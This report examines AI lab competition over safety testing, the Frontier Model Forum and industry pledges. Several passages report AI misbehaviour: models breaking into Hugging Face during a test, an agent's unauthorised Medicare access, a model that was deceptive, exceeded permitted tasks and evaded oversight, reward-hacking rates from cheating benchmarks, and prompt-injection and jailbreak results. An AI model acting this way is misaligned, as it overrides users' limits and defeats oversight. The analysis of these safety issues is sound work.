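OpenAI has already caused harm of this kind. In July 2026, its models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a safety test, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian Medicare portal. These incidents don't seem to have driven businesses away, since OpenAI's sales to them grew in the third quarter. However, the public learned of the Medicare case only in late September.

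Safety is also hard for customers to judge. They can check a model's price and speed in an afternoon, but can't easily find out what it would do in a rare and dangerous situation. Even specialists miss problems. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used an automated monitor to look for cheating in records of what agents had done. Because the monitor can overlook cases, the institute treats its results as the minimum amount of cheating.

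Models go out of date so quickly that even a month of extra testing uses up much of the period when they earn the most. Some outside testers told Axios that labs now give them days instead of weeks to study a model before release.

Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't usually skip clinical trials. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make selling unsafe drugs expensive. They also acknowledge that being first may matter less than labs think. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if it loses little by coming second, it has little reason to rush.

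### Two labs with a model nearly ready

Labs A and B can each spend another month testing a model or ship it early. The table gives their hypothetical profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B tests | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A ships early** | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B tests, A earns $6 billion by testing and $8 billion by shipping early. If B ships early, A earns $2 billion by testing and $3 billion by shipping early. A therefore does better by shipping early whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both ship early and earn $3 billion each, although each would have earned $6 billion if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

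Now suppose that a lab has to pay a penalty whenever it ships early. Testing becomes A's better choice in both situations if:

8 − penalty < 6 (when B tests), and 3 − penalty < 2 (when B ships early).

The penalty has to be above $2 billion to satisfy the first condition and above $1 billion to satisfy the second, so anything above $2 billion is enough. With a penalty of $2.5 billion, for example, shipping early brings A $5.5 billion if B tests and $0.5 billion if B doesn't. Both labs then test, so neither pays the penalty.

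A penalty between $1 billion and $2 billion is less useful. At $1.5 billion, A prefers to ship early if it expects B to test (6.5 against 6), but to test if it expects B to ship early (2 against 1.5). One lab may then ship early while the other tests, and the lab that tests earns less.

Real labs release models every few months, which makes cooperation easier. If A ships early once, it earns an extra $2 billion. But if B responds by never testing again, both labs earn $3 billion instead of $6 billion in every later round, so A loses more in the next round alone than it gained by shipping early. The threat of this response can deter A only if B can tell that A cut its testing short. It won't deter A if A expects one release to put it so far ahead that later rounds won't matter.

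### What could supply the penalty

Customers could pressure labs to be safer by refusing to buy a model that its developer hadn't tested properly. They would need to know how much testing was enough and whether the lab had done it. They would also have to care about more than their own losses, since a dangerous model may work very well for the company that pays for it.

Courts could make labs pay for the damage they cause. A lab deciding whether to test would consider the payment multiplied by the chance of having to make it. If shipping early created a one-in-ten chance of an accident, an expected penalty of $2 billion would require damages of $20 billion, which a large lab could probably pay. If the chance were one in 1,000, the damages would have to be $2 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth on its first day of trading. Because a bankrupt company can't pay in full, lawsuits can discourage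 frequent, moderate harms much better than rare disasters. Amodei wants labs to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but thinks liability isn't enough without regulation.

An insurer could charge more to a lab that skipped tests, so skipping them would cost the lab money even in years without an accident. But the insurer would have to estimate the chance of a kind of accident that has never happened, and Askell and colleagues point out that the largest losses may be too big for any insurer to cover.

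The labs could also set up a joint body with the power to fine or expel members, as some other industries have done. But a lab could refuse to join, whereas a law can apply to every developer that sells in a country. Even so, a regulator that can't judge a model's risk may be too strict or too lenient, and a developer may move to a country with weaker rules.

### When would rivals cooperate?

Askell and colleagues give five conditions that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. They can all be expressed as changes to the two-lab example:

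| Condition | What it would mean for A |
|---|---|
| High trust | A is more confident that B will test |
| Shared upside | Both labs testing brings A more than $6 billion |
| Low exposure | Testing while B ships early still brings A more than $2 billion |
| Low advantage | Shipping early while B tests brings A less than $8 billion |
| Shared downside | Both labs shipping early brings A less than $3 billion |

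It may seem that trust would solve most of the problem, but in this example it makes things worse. Let *p* be the chance that B tests, as A sees it. On average, A can expect:

Testing: 6*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 4*p*

Shipping early: 8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p*

Shipping early is better by 1 + *p*. The more A trusts B to test, the more it gains by not testing.

Trust becomes useful when shipping early has a smaller advantage. Suppose customers are wary of undertested models, so a lab that ships early on its own earns $5 billion instead of $8 billion. If *p* is the probability that B tests, A's average from shipping early is 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*. Testing is better whenever *p* is above one half, so A will test if it thinks B probably will. A promise from B, or an outsider who can confirm what B is doing, could then change A's decision.

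Close competition makes all this harder because a short delay can decide which lab has the best model. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are similar in price and ability, and many customers already use both.

The model leaves out a lot. Testing is a matter of degree, and a lab may test too little because it underestimates a danger. Labs can also disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement, especially if the agreement is vague.

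### When labs held a model back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release on 28 September. *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* (NDTV Profit) reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to give up on hard tasks, but was more deceptive and sometimes tried to use outside tools when doing so was risky. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that it also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was "a trade-off" in anything to do with safety.

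These are faults that a business customer would notice. A company can't hand its accounts to an agent that misreports what it has done, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel the model as well as a public one. The cancellation also hurt OpenAI's business less than it sounds, because customers had a new flagship to use while they waited. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

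OpenAI was also under political pressure. Australia's prime minister had disclosed the Medicare breach five days before the cancellation, and the White House hosted a meeting of lab leaders the day after it.

OpenAI had been more willing to accept misbehaviour when it had more to gain. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September although the model sometimes tries to evade oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. That release let OpenAI claim the lead over its main rival, whereas GPT-6.1 would have been a follow-up only weeks later. But GPT-6.1 also did worse in the tests, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI lowered its standards to win.

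On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to protect its models from theft and make their behaviour more reliable. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Amodei called the delay a precaution and said it would last longer if the safety work wasn't finished. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models.

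Delaying training doesn't reduce Anthropic's sales today, but it could leave the company with an older model than its rivals in 2027. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Better security also has commercial value, because a thief who copied a Claude model could sell access to it.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* is more suspicious. It points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can confirm the new one, and that products such as Fable 5.2 came out as usual. It still accepts that some delay probably happened, because Anthropic also reported one in its prospectus, where a false statement would have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news came out. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors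 thought of the delay, though they evidently didn't panic.

Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If so, that was a larger sacrifice than the training delay. But Anthropic hasn't always been this cautious. Fladgate reports that in September it declined to give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time this had happened with a major model.

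Both labs held something back without a promise that the other would do the same, contrary to what the two-lab example predicts. Reputation, government attention and the beliefs of the people in charge can change the payoffs. But a lab will only do so much alone. According to Zvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research, and it treats a broader slowdown as a matter for the whole industry.

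### When customers wanted fewer safeguards

Safety measures that protect the public can make customers less safe. Some customers disliked Anthropic's 30-day storage of Fable conversations, which helps the company spot misuse that a single message might not reveal. For a hospital or law firm, letting a supplier store confidential conversations is a security risk, even if the purpose is to protect other people from hackers or terrorists.

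It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the policy, since Zvi lists it as only one of several causes of the third-quarter slowdown. The temporary exception for Fable 5.2 gives eligible customers the privacy they wanted, but it leaves Anthropic less able to detect misuse.

Anthropic plans to run its monitoring inside customers' own storage, and competition for cautious customers gave it a reason to build this. The change may be better for everyone, because customers wouldn't have to choose between privacy and safety checks. The public has more at stake than the paying customers in whether the new monitoring catches as much misuse as the old arrangement.

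Anthropic had a $200 million deal with the US Defense Department by August 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. The two then fell out over limits on the use of Claude. The department wanted to remove them, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that select and attack targets without human control. By the time Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, it was suing the department, according to AnIntent's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO at a $965 Billion Valuation*.

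Here the customer was pushing for fewer restrictions, and the people those restrictions protected were not party to the contract. Anthropic could afford to refuse. Even if it had received the whole $200 million in 2026, that would have been about 0.6% of its revenue for the first nine months of the year. A smaller lab that depended on the military might have agreed. A company in a dispute with a government also risks more than the direct revenue, because the government can influence other customers and write the rules for the industry.

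### How often do agents cheat?

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker of its results in early December 2026. One of the 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI passes a check without doing the task. For example, an agent asked to fix a program might alter the test that the program fails.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating, across 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
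| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If a company's agents met 1,000 similar opportunities to cheat, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about eight times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times, based on figures in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Gray Swan also worries that a habit of cheating on small tasks could lead to worse behaviour on important ones.

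CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, produced a different order. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated least, 11% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Muse Spark 1.3 came second with 39%, so OpenAI, which took the top four places in Gray Swan's ranking, placed third at best, though CheatBench may have tested older OpenAI models. Grok did badly on both tests, cheating 78% of the time on CheatBench.

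A model that cheats less doesn't necessarily resist attacks better. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download, did worst, at 94.3%. A buyer whose agents read emails from strangers might reasonably care more about prompt injection than about cheating.

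Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. But it also sells testing to frontier labs, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. The tracker is too new to have affected many purchases, and the earlier evidence about buyers is mixed. Companies in the 2024 Menlo Ventures survey cited security and safety when they switched models, but people don't always act on the reasons they give. SpaceXAI gained ground among Ramp's customers in October 2026, despite Grok's tendency to cheat. Those customers couldn't have seen Gray Swan's figures, and some may have cared more about Grok's price or abilities.

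A customer can also keep using a model that cheats and try to control it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help, and that companies can monitor their agents. Controlling the model this way may be cheaper than changing suppliers, but it reduces the pressure on the lab to fix it.

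## What does the Frontier Model Forum do?

The Frontier Model Forum is a small industry body through which six large AI developers warn each other about dangers, write guidance on testing, and fund outside research. It has no published power to make members test a model for longer or to fine those that don't, so it can't use penalties to stop competing labs from rushing their releases. It can make it easier for labs to be careful, because a lab that hears about a flaw from a rival doesn't have to discover it through an accident.

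### Members, money and control

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. According to the Forum, Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 after showing that they were building or deploying frontier models and had a record of making them safer. The Forum falls under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations, and its members fund it through fees.

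The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. The Forum had four members for most of the first year and six in the second, so each probably pays about $500,000 a year. Anthropic took in $500,000 every four minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, transcribed by Siviq, shows that it spent $1.03 million, less than its income, with about a fifth going to lawyers.

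Each member company appoints one director, and most of the six directors listed in the annual report work on policy or public affairs for their companies. When the Forum launched, its founders promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", according to the Frontier Model Forum. The current description of its governance lists only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and a board of company representatives.

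The Forum gets its money and its directors from six companies, so it is unlikely to criticise any of them in public. It says that it provides public benefits and does not lobby. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress, Meserole (2026) said he would not advocate specific policies, but he advised policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in policymakers following that advice.

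To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the forum's *Membership* page. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for dealing with those risks. It must also have a safety review that could delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and promise at least three years of funding.

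These are conditions for joining, and they include no fine, suspension or expulsion for a member that later lowers its standards. They are also broad. A member must support outside evaluations, for example, but no condition specifies which models the evaluators must see. Anthropic could therefore withhold Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute before the model's release without breaking any of them.

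The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. The leading Chinese developers are probably close enough to the frontier to qualify on ability, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not members. Neither are SpaceXAI, Mistral and Cohere. The membership list doesn't show whether any of them applied. SpaceXAI's absence is worrying because its Grok model often cheats in tests.

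### The information-sharing agreement

The Forum first shared information through informal briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent, the Forum made sure researchers at the other companies knew about them. In March 2025 all six members signed a formal agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

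| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws in a model or its safeguards | Jailbreaks, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | A hacking group and its methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, acting without human control |

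Suppose researchers at Google find a prompt that makes Gemini write working malware. The agreement covers the prompt because it is a vulnerability, but sharing is voluntary, so Google can either keep it private or send it in confidence to the other five members. The agreement doesn't cover sharing with governments, universities or SpaceXAI, although Google could approach them separately.

Anthropic could then try the prompt on Claude, train Claude to refuse it and add it to future safety tests, but it would not be allowed to use the prompt to make Claude a better programmer for paying customers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. Google would have trouble checking that Anthropic had kept to these uses, because it can't see what Anthropic trains its models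 on.

Labs have less to lose by sharing information about jailbreaks than about capabilities of concern. A lab that warns its rivals that an unreleased model can break into well-protected networks also tells them how far ahead it is. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared the information covered by the agreement. Its three examples were security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, none of which is clearly a warning about a dangerous new capability.

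The members have also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" biology and cybersecurity prompts, which could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The Forum wants to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

It is hard to tell how much safer any of this has made the models. In May 2026 the Forum said that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not name any flaw that a member had fixed or say how many warnings members had sent. Some of the material would help attackers, and the companies want to protect their intellectual property and stay within competition law. These are reasons to withhold the jailbreaks themselves, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings and how long members took to act on them without helping attackers.

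The Forum also defends its voluntary approach, arguing that sharing depends on trust and that companies will share less if they fear a regulator's penalty, a lawsuit or a loss of competitive advantage. This is plausible, since few companies would voluntarily report a mistake that might get them fined. But under this approach a company can also stay silent about the mistakes that would embarrass it most. For example, the agreement left OpenAI free to tell the other members about the Medicare breach straight away or not at all.

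### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum distinguishes sharing information from two other jobs, reporting incidents and responding to them. The examples in the last row are hypothetical.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ideally before any harm | After an incident, within a set time | As soon as the developer identifies an incident |
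| Who takes part | Developers, researchers and governments | The developer and a public authority | The developer's own teams, the people affected and outside specialists |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Public oversight | Limiting the damage and recovering |
| Example | A lab warns its rivals that text hidden in an email can take over an AI agent | A lab notifies a regulator that its agent has copied a hospital's records | The lab shuts down the agent and helps the hospital secure its computers |

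The distinction affects what the law should require. Suppose a lab's agent tries to copy the hospital's records but a password stops it. If telling other labs about this near miss also created a duty to report it to a regulator, the lab's lawyers might advise against telling anyone. The Forum therefore wants mandatory reports only for incidents that meet a clear threshold, with voluntary channels for near misses. It also wants deadlines that leave enough time to analyze an incident thoroughly, because a hurried report may be wrong.

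The Forum's members are among the companies that would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow rules. A near miss may also be the only warning before a disaster, and regulators may not learn about it if six rivals share it confidentially with each other. The Forum cites aviation as an industry to learn from. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which neither employs nor regulates them. A similar arrangement for AI would give companies the confidentiality they want without leaving them in control of the information.

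### Joint action against distillation

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to catch Chinese developers copying their models, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The copying method is distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a strong model's answers. Labs often distill their own models. When someone does it covertly or against the lab's terms, the Forum calls it adversarial distillation.

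Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the fuller version in The Star, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

Copiers particularly want a model's reasoning, which labs usually hide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* describes some ways to extract it, such as asking for step-by-step solutions to hard science problems, or having the model grade another model's work and explain the marks. But a teacher might make the same requests, so a lab can't identify a copier from a few questions.

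Sharing information could help labs detect someone trying to copy their models. Suppose that person opens 900 accounts, split equally among three labs. Each lab sees only 300, which may not look unusual among millions of users. If one lab notices that its 300 accounts all use similar wording, it can tell the other two what to look for.

Observers disagree about whether the labs are protecting the public or their own sales. Meserole argued in his testimony that copying is a safety problem, because a copied model can acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. A hostile government could use such a model for cyberattacks, and if the copier publishes it, criminals can use it too. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a national security research institute in Washington, treats the copying as industrial espionage and calls the labs' cooperation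 a strong first step.

City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the same cooperation as an effort to protect the labs' commercial edge while Chinese rivals weaken their pricing power. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the labs billions of dollars a year in profit.

Whether distillation is considered acceptable also usually depends more on competition than on danger. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate that people largely accept distillation by researchers who aren't trying to build a commercial competitor. A rule based only on safety would depend on what the distilled model could do and whether it had safeguards.

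Some critics see the campaign as part of a wider attempt to hold back competitors. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai refers to the "so-called" risk of adversarial distillation and links the labs' warnings to American limits on chip exports. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were also warning policymakers about powerful open models, however their developers had built them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed labs stand to benefit if those models face more scrutiny.

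Tech Brew gives both national security and lost business as motives, which seems right. When a lab blocks the account of someone copying its model, it protects its sales and may prevent a dangerous model from spreading. The commercial benefit is more certain, because a copy can take customers even if nobody misuses it. Having both motives creates a problem under the agreement, because it allows members to use shared information only for safety and security. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what competition and export law allow companies to share, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

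Labs can cooperate against copiers much more easily than they can agree to test models for longer, because a lab that blocks a copier gives up little revenue and protects its own product. The joint action is therefore weak evidence that the members would make sacrifices together. It also may not stop the copying. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the industry's own defences are necessary but insufficient, and that the government should step in.

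### Guidance on tests and safeguards

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, according to its *Publications* list. The technical reports are mainly about safety frameworks, the published policies in which labs explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The reports cover how to set thresholds, test for dangerous capabilities, choose safeguards and use outside assessors.

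In a typical framework, a lab first identifies a risk, such as a model that helps people attack power stations. It then sets a threshold, perhaps when the model can help someone without expert skills. The lab tests each new model against that threshold and adds safeguards if the model reaches it. Every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). But each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether a model has reached it.

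The Forum's newest guidance deals with a problem that became obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Fable after Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that a week later, outsiders still didn't know whether the jailbreak was severe, or whether it was a jailbreak at all.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Assessors score how much ability the jailbreak unlocks, the range of tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to discover. A prompt that any user could paste in to get a working cyberattack would rate as far more serious than one that takes an expert weeks to set up and produces only textbook information.

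A shared scale could help a lab decide what to fix first, and make it harder for a rival or an official to exaggerate a minor flaw. It will work only if different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, which the Forum is still testing. All six members except Meta supplied statements supporting the framework. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

### The AI Safety Fund

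The Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to pay for independent research. The donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund totals $12 million, according to the annual report.

| Round | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | $4 million | About $330,000 |
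| Second, November 2025 | 11 | More than $5.2 million | About $470,000 |

The two rounds leave less than $3 million, which the Forum plans to spend on narrow projects aimed at urgent problems.

The fund has produced at least one safety test, the Virology Capabilities Test, built by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Its 322 questions are about solving practical problems in virus experiments. A lab can use it to see whether a model would help someone fix a failed experiment, an ability that could be useful to terrorists as well as scientists. The Forum has made the test available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics.

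The second round attracted more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that scheme, or secretly work against their users. Another, Morgan State University, is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI.

The fund used to be more independent of the labs. An earlier version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page describes it as independently administered by Meridian, an outside organisation. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now manages the money itself. The Forum says the second-round projects were chosen through a rigorous review, and several of them could produce results awkward for its members. Still, researchers who want another grant now have to apply to a body whose board consists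 of the companies they study.

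## What have the labs jointly promised, and have they kept it?

By the end of 2024, AI companies had kept a little over half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023, judging by what they published. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of 30 tests, and Apple did worst, meeting four. The labs have made more promises since then, some of which outsiders can hardly check.

| Pledge | Who signed | Main promise | When | What outsiders can check |
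|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16 | Test models, share information about dangers, protect models from theft | Immediately | Whatever the companies publish |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Publish a safety framework | By February 2025 | The frameworks |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Developers including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and report serious incidents | While the company sells in the EU | Less than the AI Office can |
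| US review framework, August 2026 | No public list | Let the government examine models before release | 30 days before release, under the order behind it | Almost nothing |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Set up four layers of controls and audits | December 2026 and January 2027 | What the companies announce |

Two more pledges followed, the Paris Call in November 2026 and the Dumfries House Principles in December. Both are only weeks old, so there is little evidence yet of whether the labs have kept them.

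### The 2023 promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first to sign, in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to share what they learned about risks, to guard unreleased models against theft and to reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and audio, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

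The promises were non-binding and covered only future models more powerful than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The companies said they would keep the promises until laws on the same subjects took effect.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company had a programme for catching employees who might steal a model. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

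| Company | Tests met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of the other ten | 41% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |

The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on this kind of work, but these companies are also some of the largest developers and can afford to hire people to write safety reports.

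Companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 published what their models could do, which is also advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the US government. On protecting models from theft, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (A longer version of the study gives 22.9%, but with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't be more than 21%.)

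Some marks were easy to get. Half the companies made no image or sound models, so the promise to label such content didn't apply to them, but they received full marks for it anyway. Without those marks, the overall average would fall to about 50%. Every company also got a point for belonging to a government consortium on AI safety, whether or not it shared any information there.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had not agreed to publish evidence for most of the eight promises, and describing defences against theft in detail may help a thief. A high score doesn't prove that a company kept its promise, either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

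Public documents also can't show whether a promise changed anything. Google, for example, might have tested its models just as thoroughly if it had never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, listing what they did for each promise and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise. Outsiders would still have to rely on each company's own account.

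### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk they considered intolerable. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The second promise is more demanding than any in the 2023 list, because for a company, keeping it could mean giving up its next product.

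*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. At least four of the original signatories therefore still had none ten months after the deadline.

Stelling and colleagues did the study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, many from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

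The marks are low partly because the standard is high. AI developers have not had the decades that airlines and nuclear plants have had to learn from accidents. But a company that matched the best lab on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most labs could do much better by using methods that other labs already use.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. This weakens the central promise made in Seoul, which was to stop at an intolerable level of risk. A lab that hasn't defined that level can keep releasing models without clearly breaking its promise.

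Many labs also left it unclear who could stop a release. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Without such people, the managers responsible for sales may be the ones who decide whether a model is safe enough to sell.

The study covers what the companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. Stelling and colleagues describe an edition with 33 indicators in six areas, and most of the indicators cover more than frameworks. The summer 2026 index also ranked Anthropic first, which makes its lead more believable. But a company can lead this field and still be far from meeting aviation's standards.

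### Promises with a law behind them

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies have to obey the AI Act whether or not they sign it. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so both also need other ways to show compliance.

Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the Act. At September's revenue rate of $50 billion a year, OpenAI could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The code is the only pledge in the table linked to a serious financial penalty, though regulators may be slow to fine a company that has signed and is cooperating.

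California instead requires large developers to publish a framework and enforces their compliance with it. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is so small relative to Anthropic's or OpenAI's revenue that it alone is unlikely to change their plans. The law may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, because a lab that commits only to say it "may consider" pausing can't easily violate that commitment.

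### A review framework that the public can't read

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that encouraged developers to give the US government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The two-month difference is large for a lab that replaces its best model every few months.

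The order also called for a framework for these voluntary reviews by 1 August. Officials finished it on time, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details just before the government briefed them, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the briefing took place on 4 August and that the government had no plan to publish the text.

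In September a group of organisations asked the administration to release its AI framework, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed the text to write its own rules and that the public should be able to oversee the government's reviews. There is good reason to keep some test methods secret, since a lab could train a model to pass them, but that reason doesn't apply to basic terms such as how long a review lasts and what happens if a model does badly. Without those terms, outsiders can't tell whether a lab has complied, and a developer that missed the briefing would have trouble deciding whether to take part.

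### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The companies wrote much of the next pledge themselves. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner in late September. He sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson, and they talked about concerns over AI regulation. Zuckerberg then discussed a set of shared principles with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped bring in other companies, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026).

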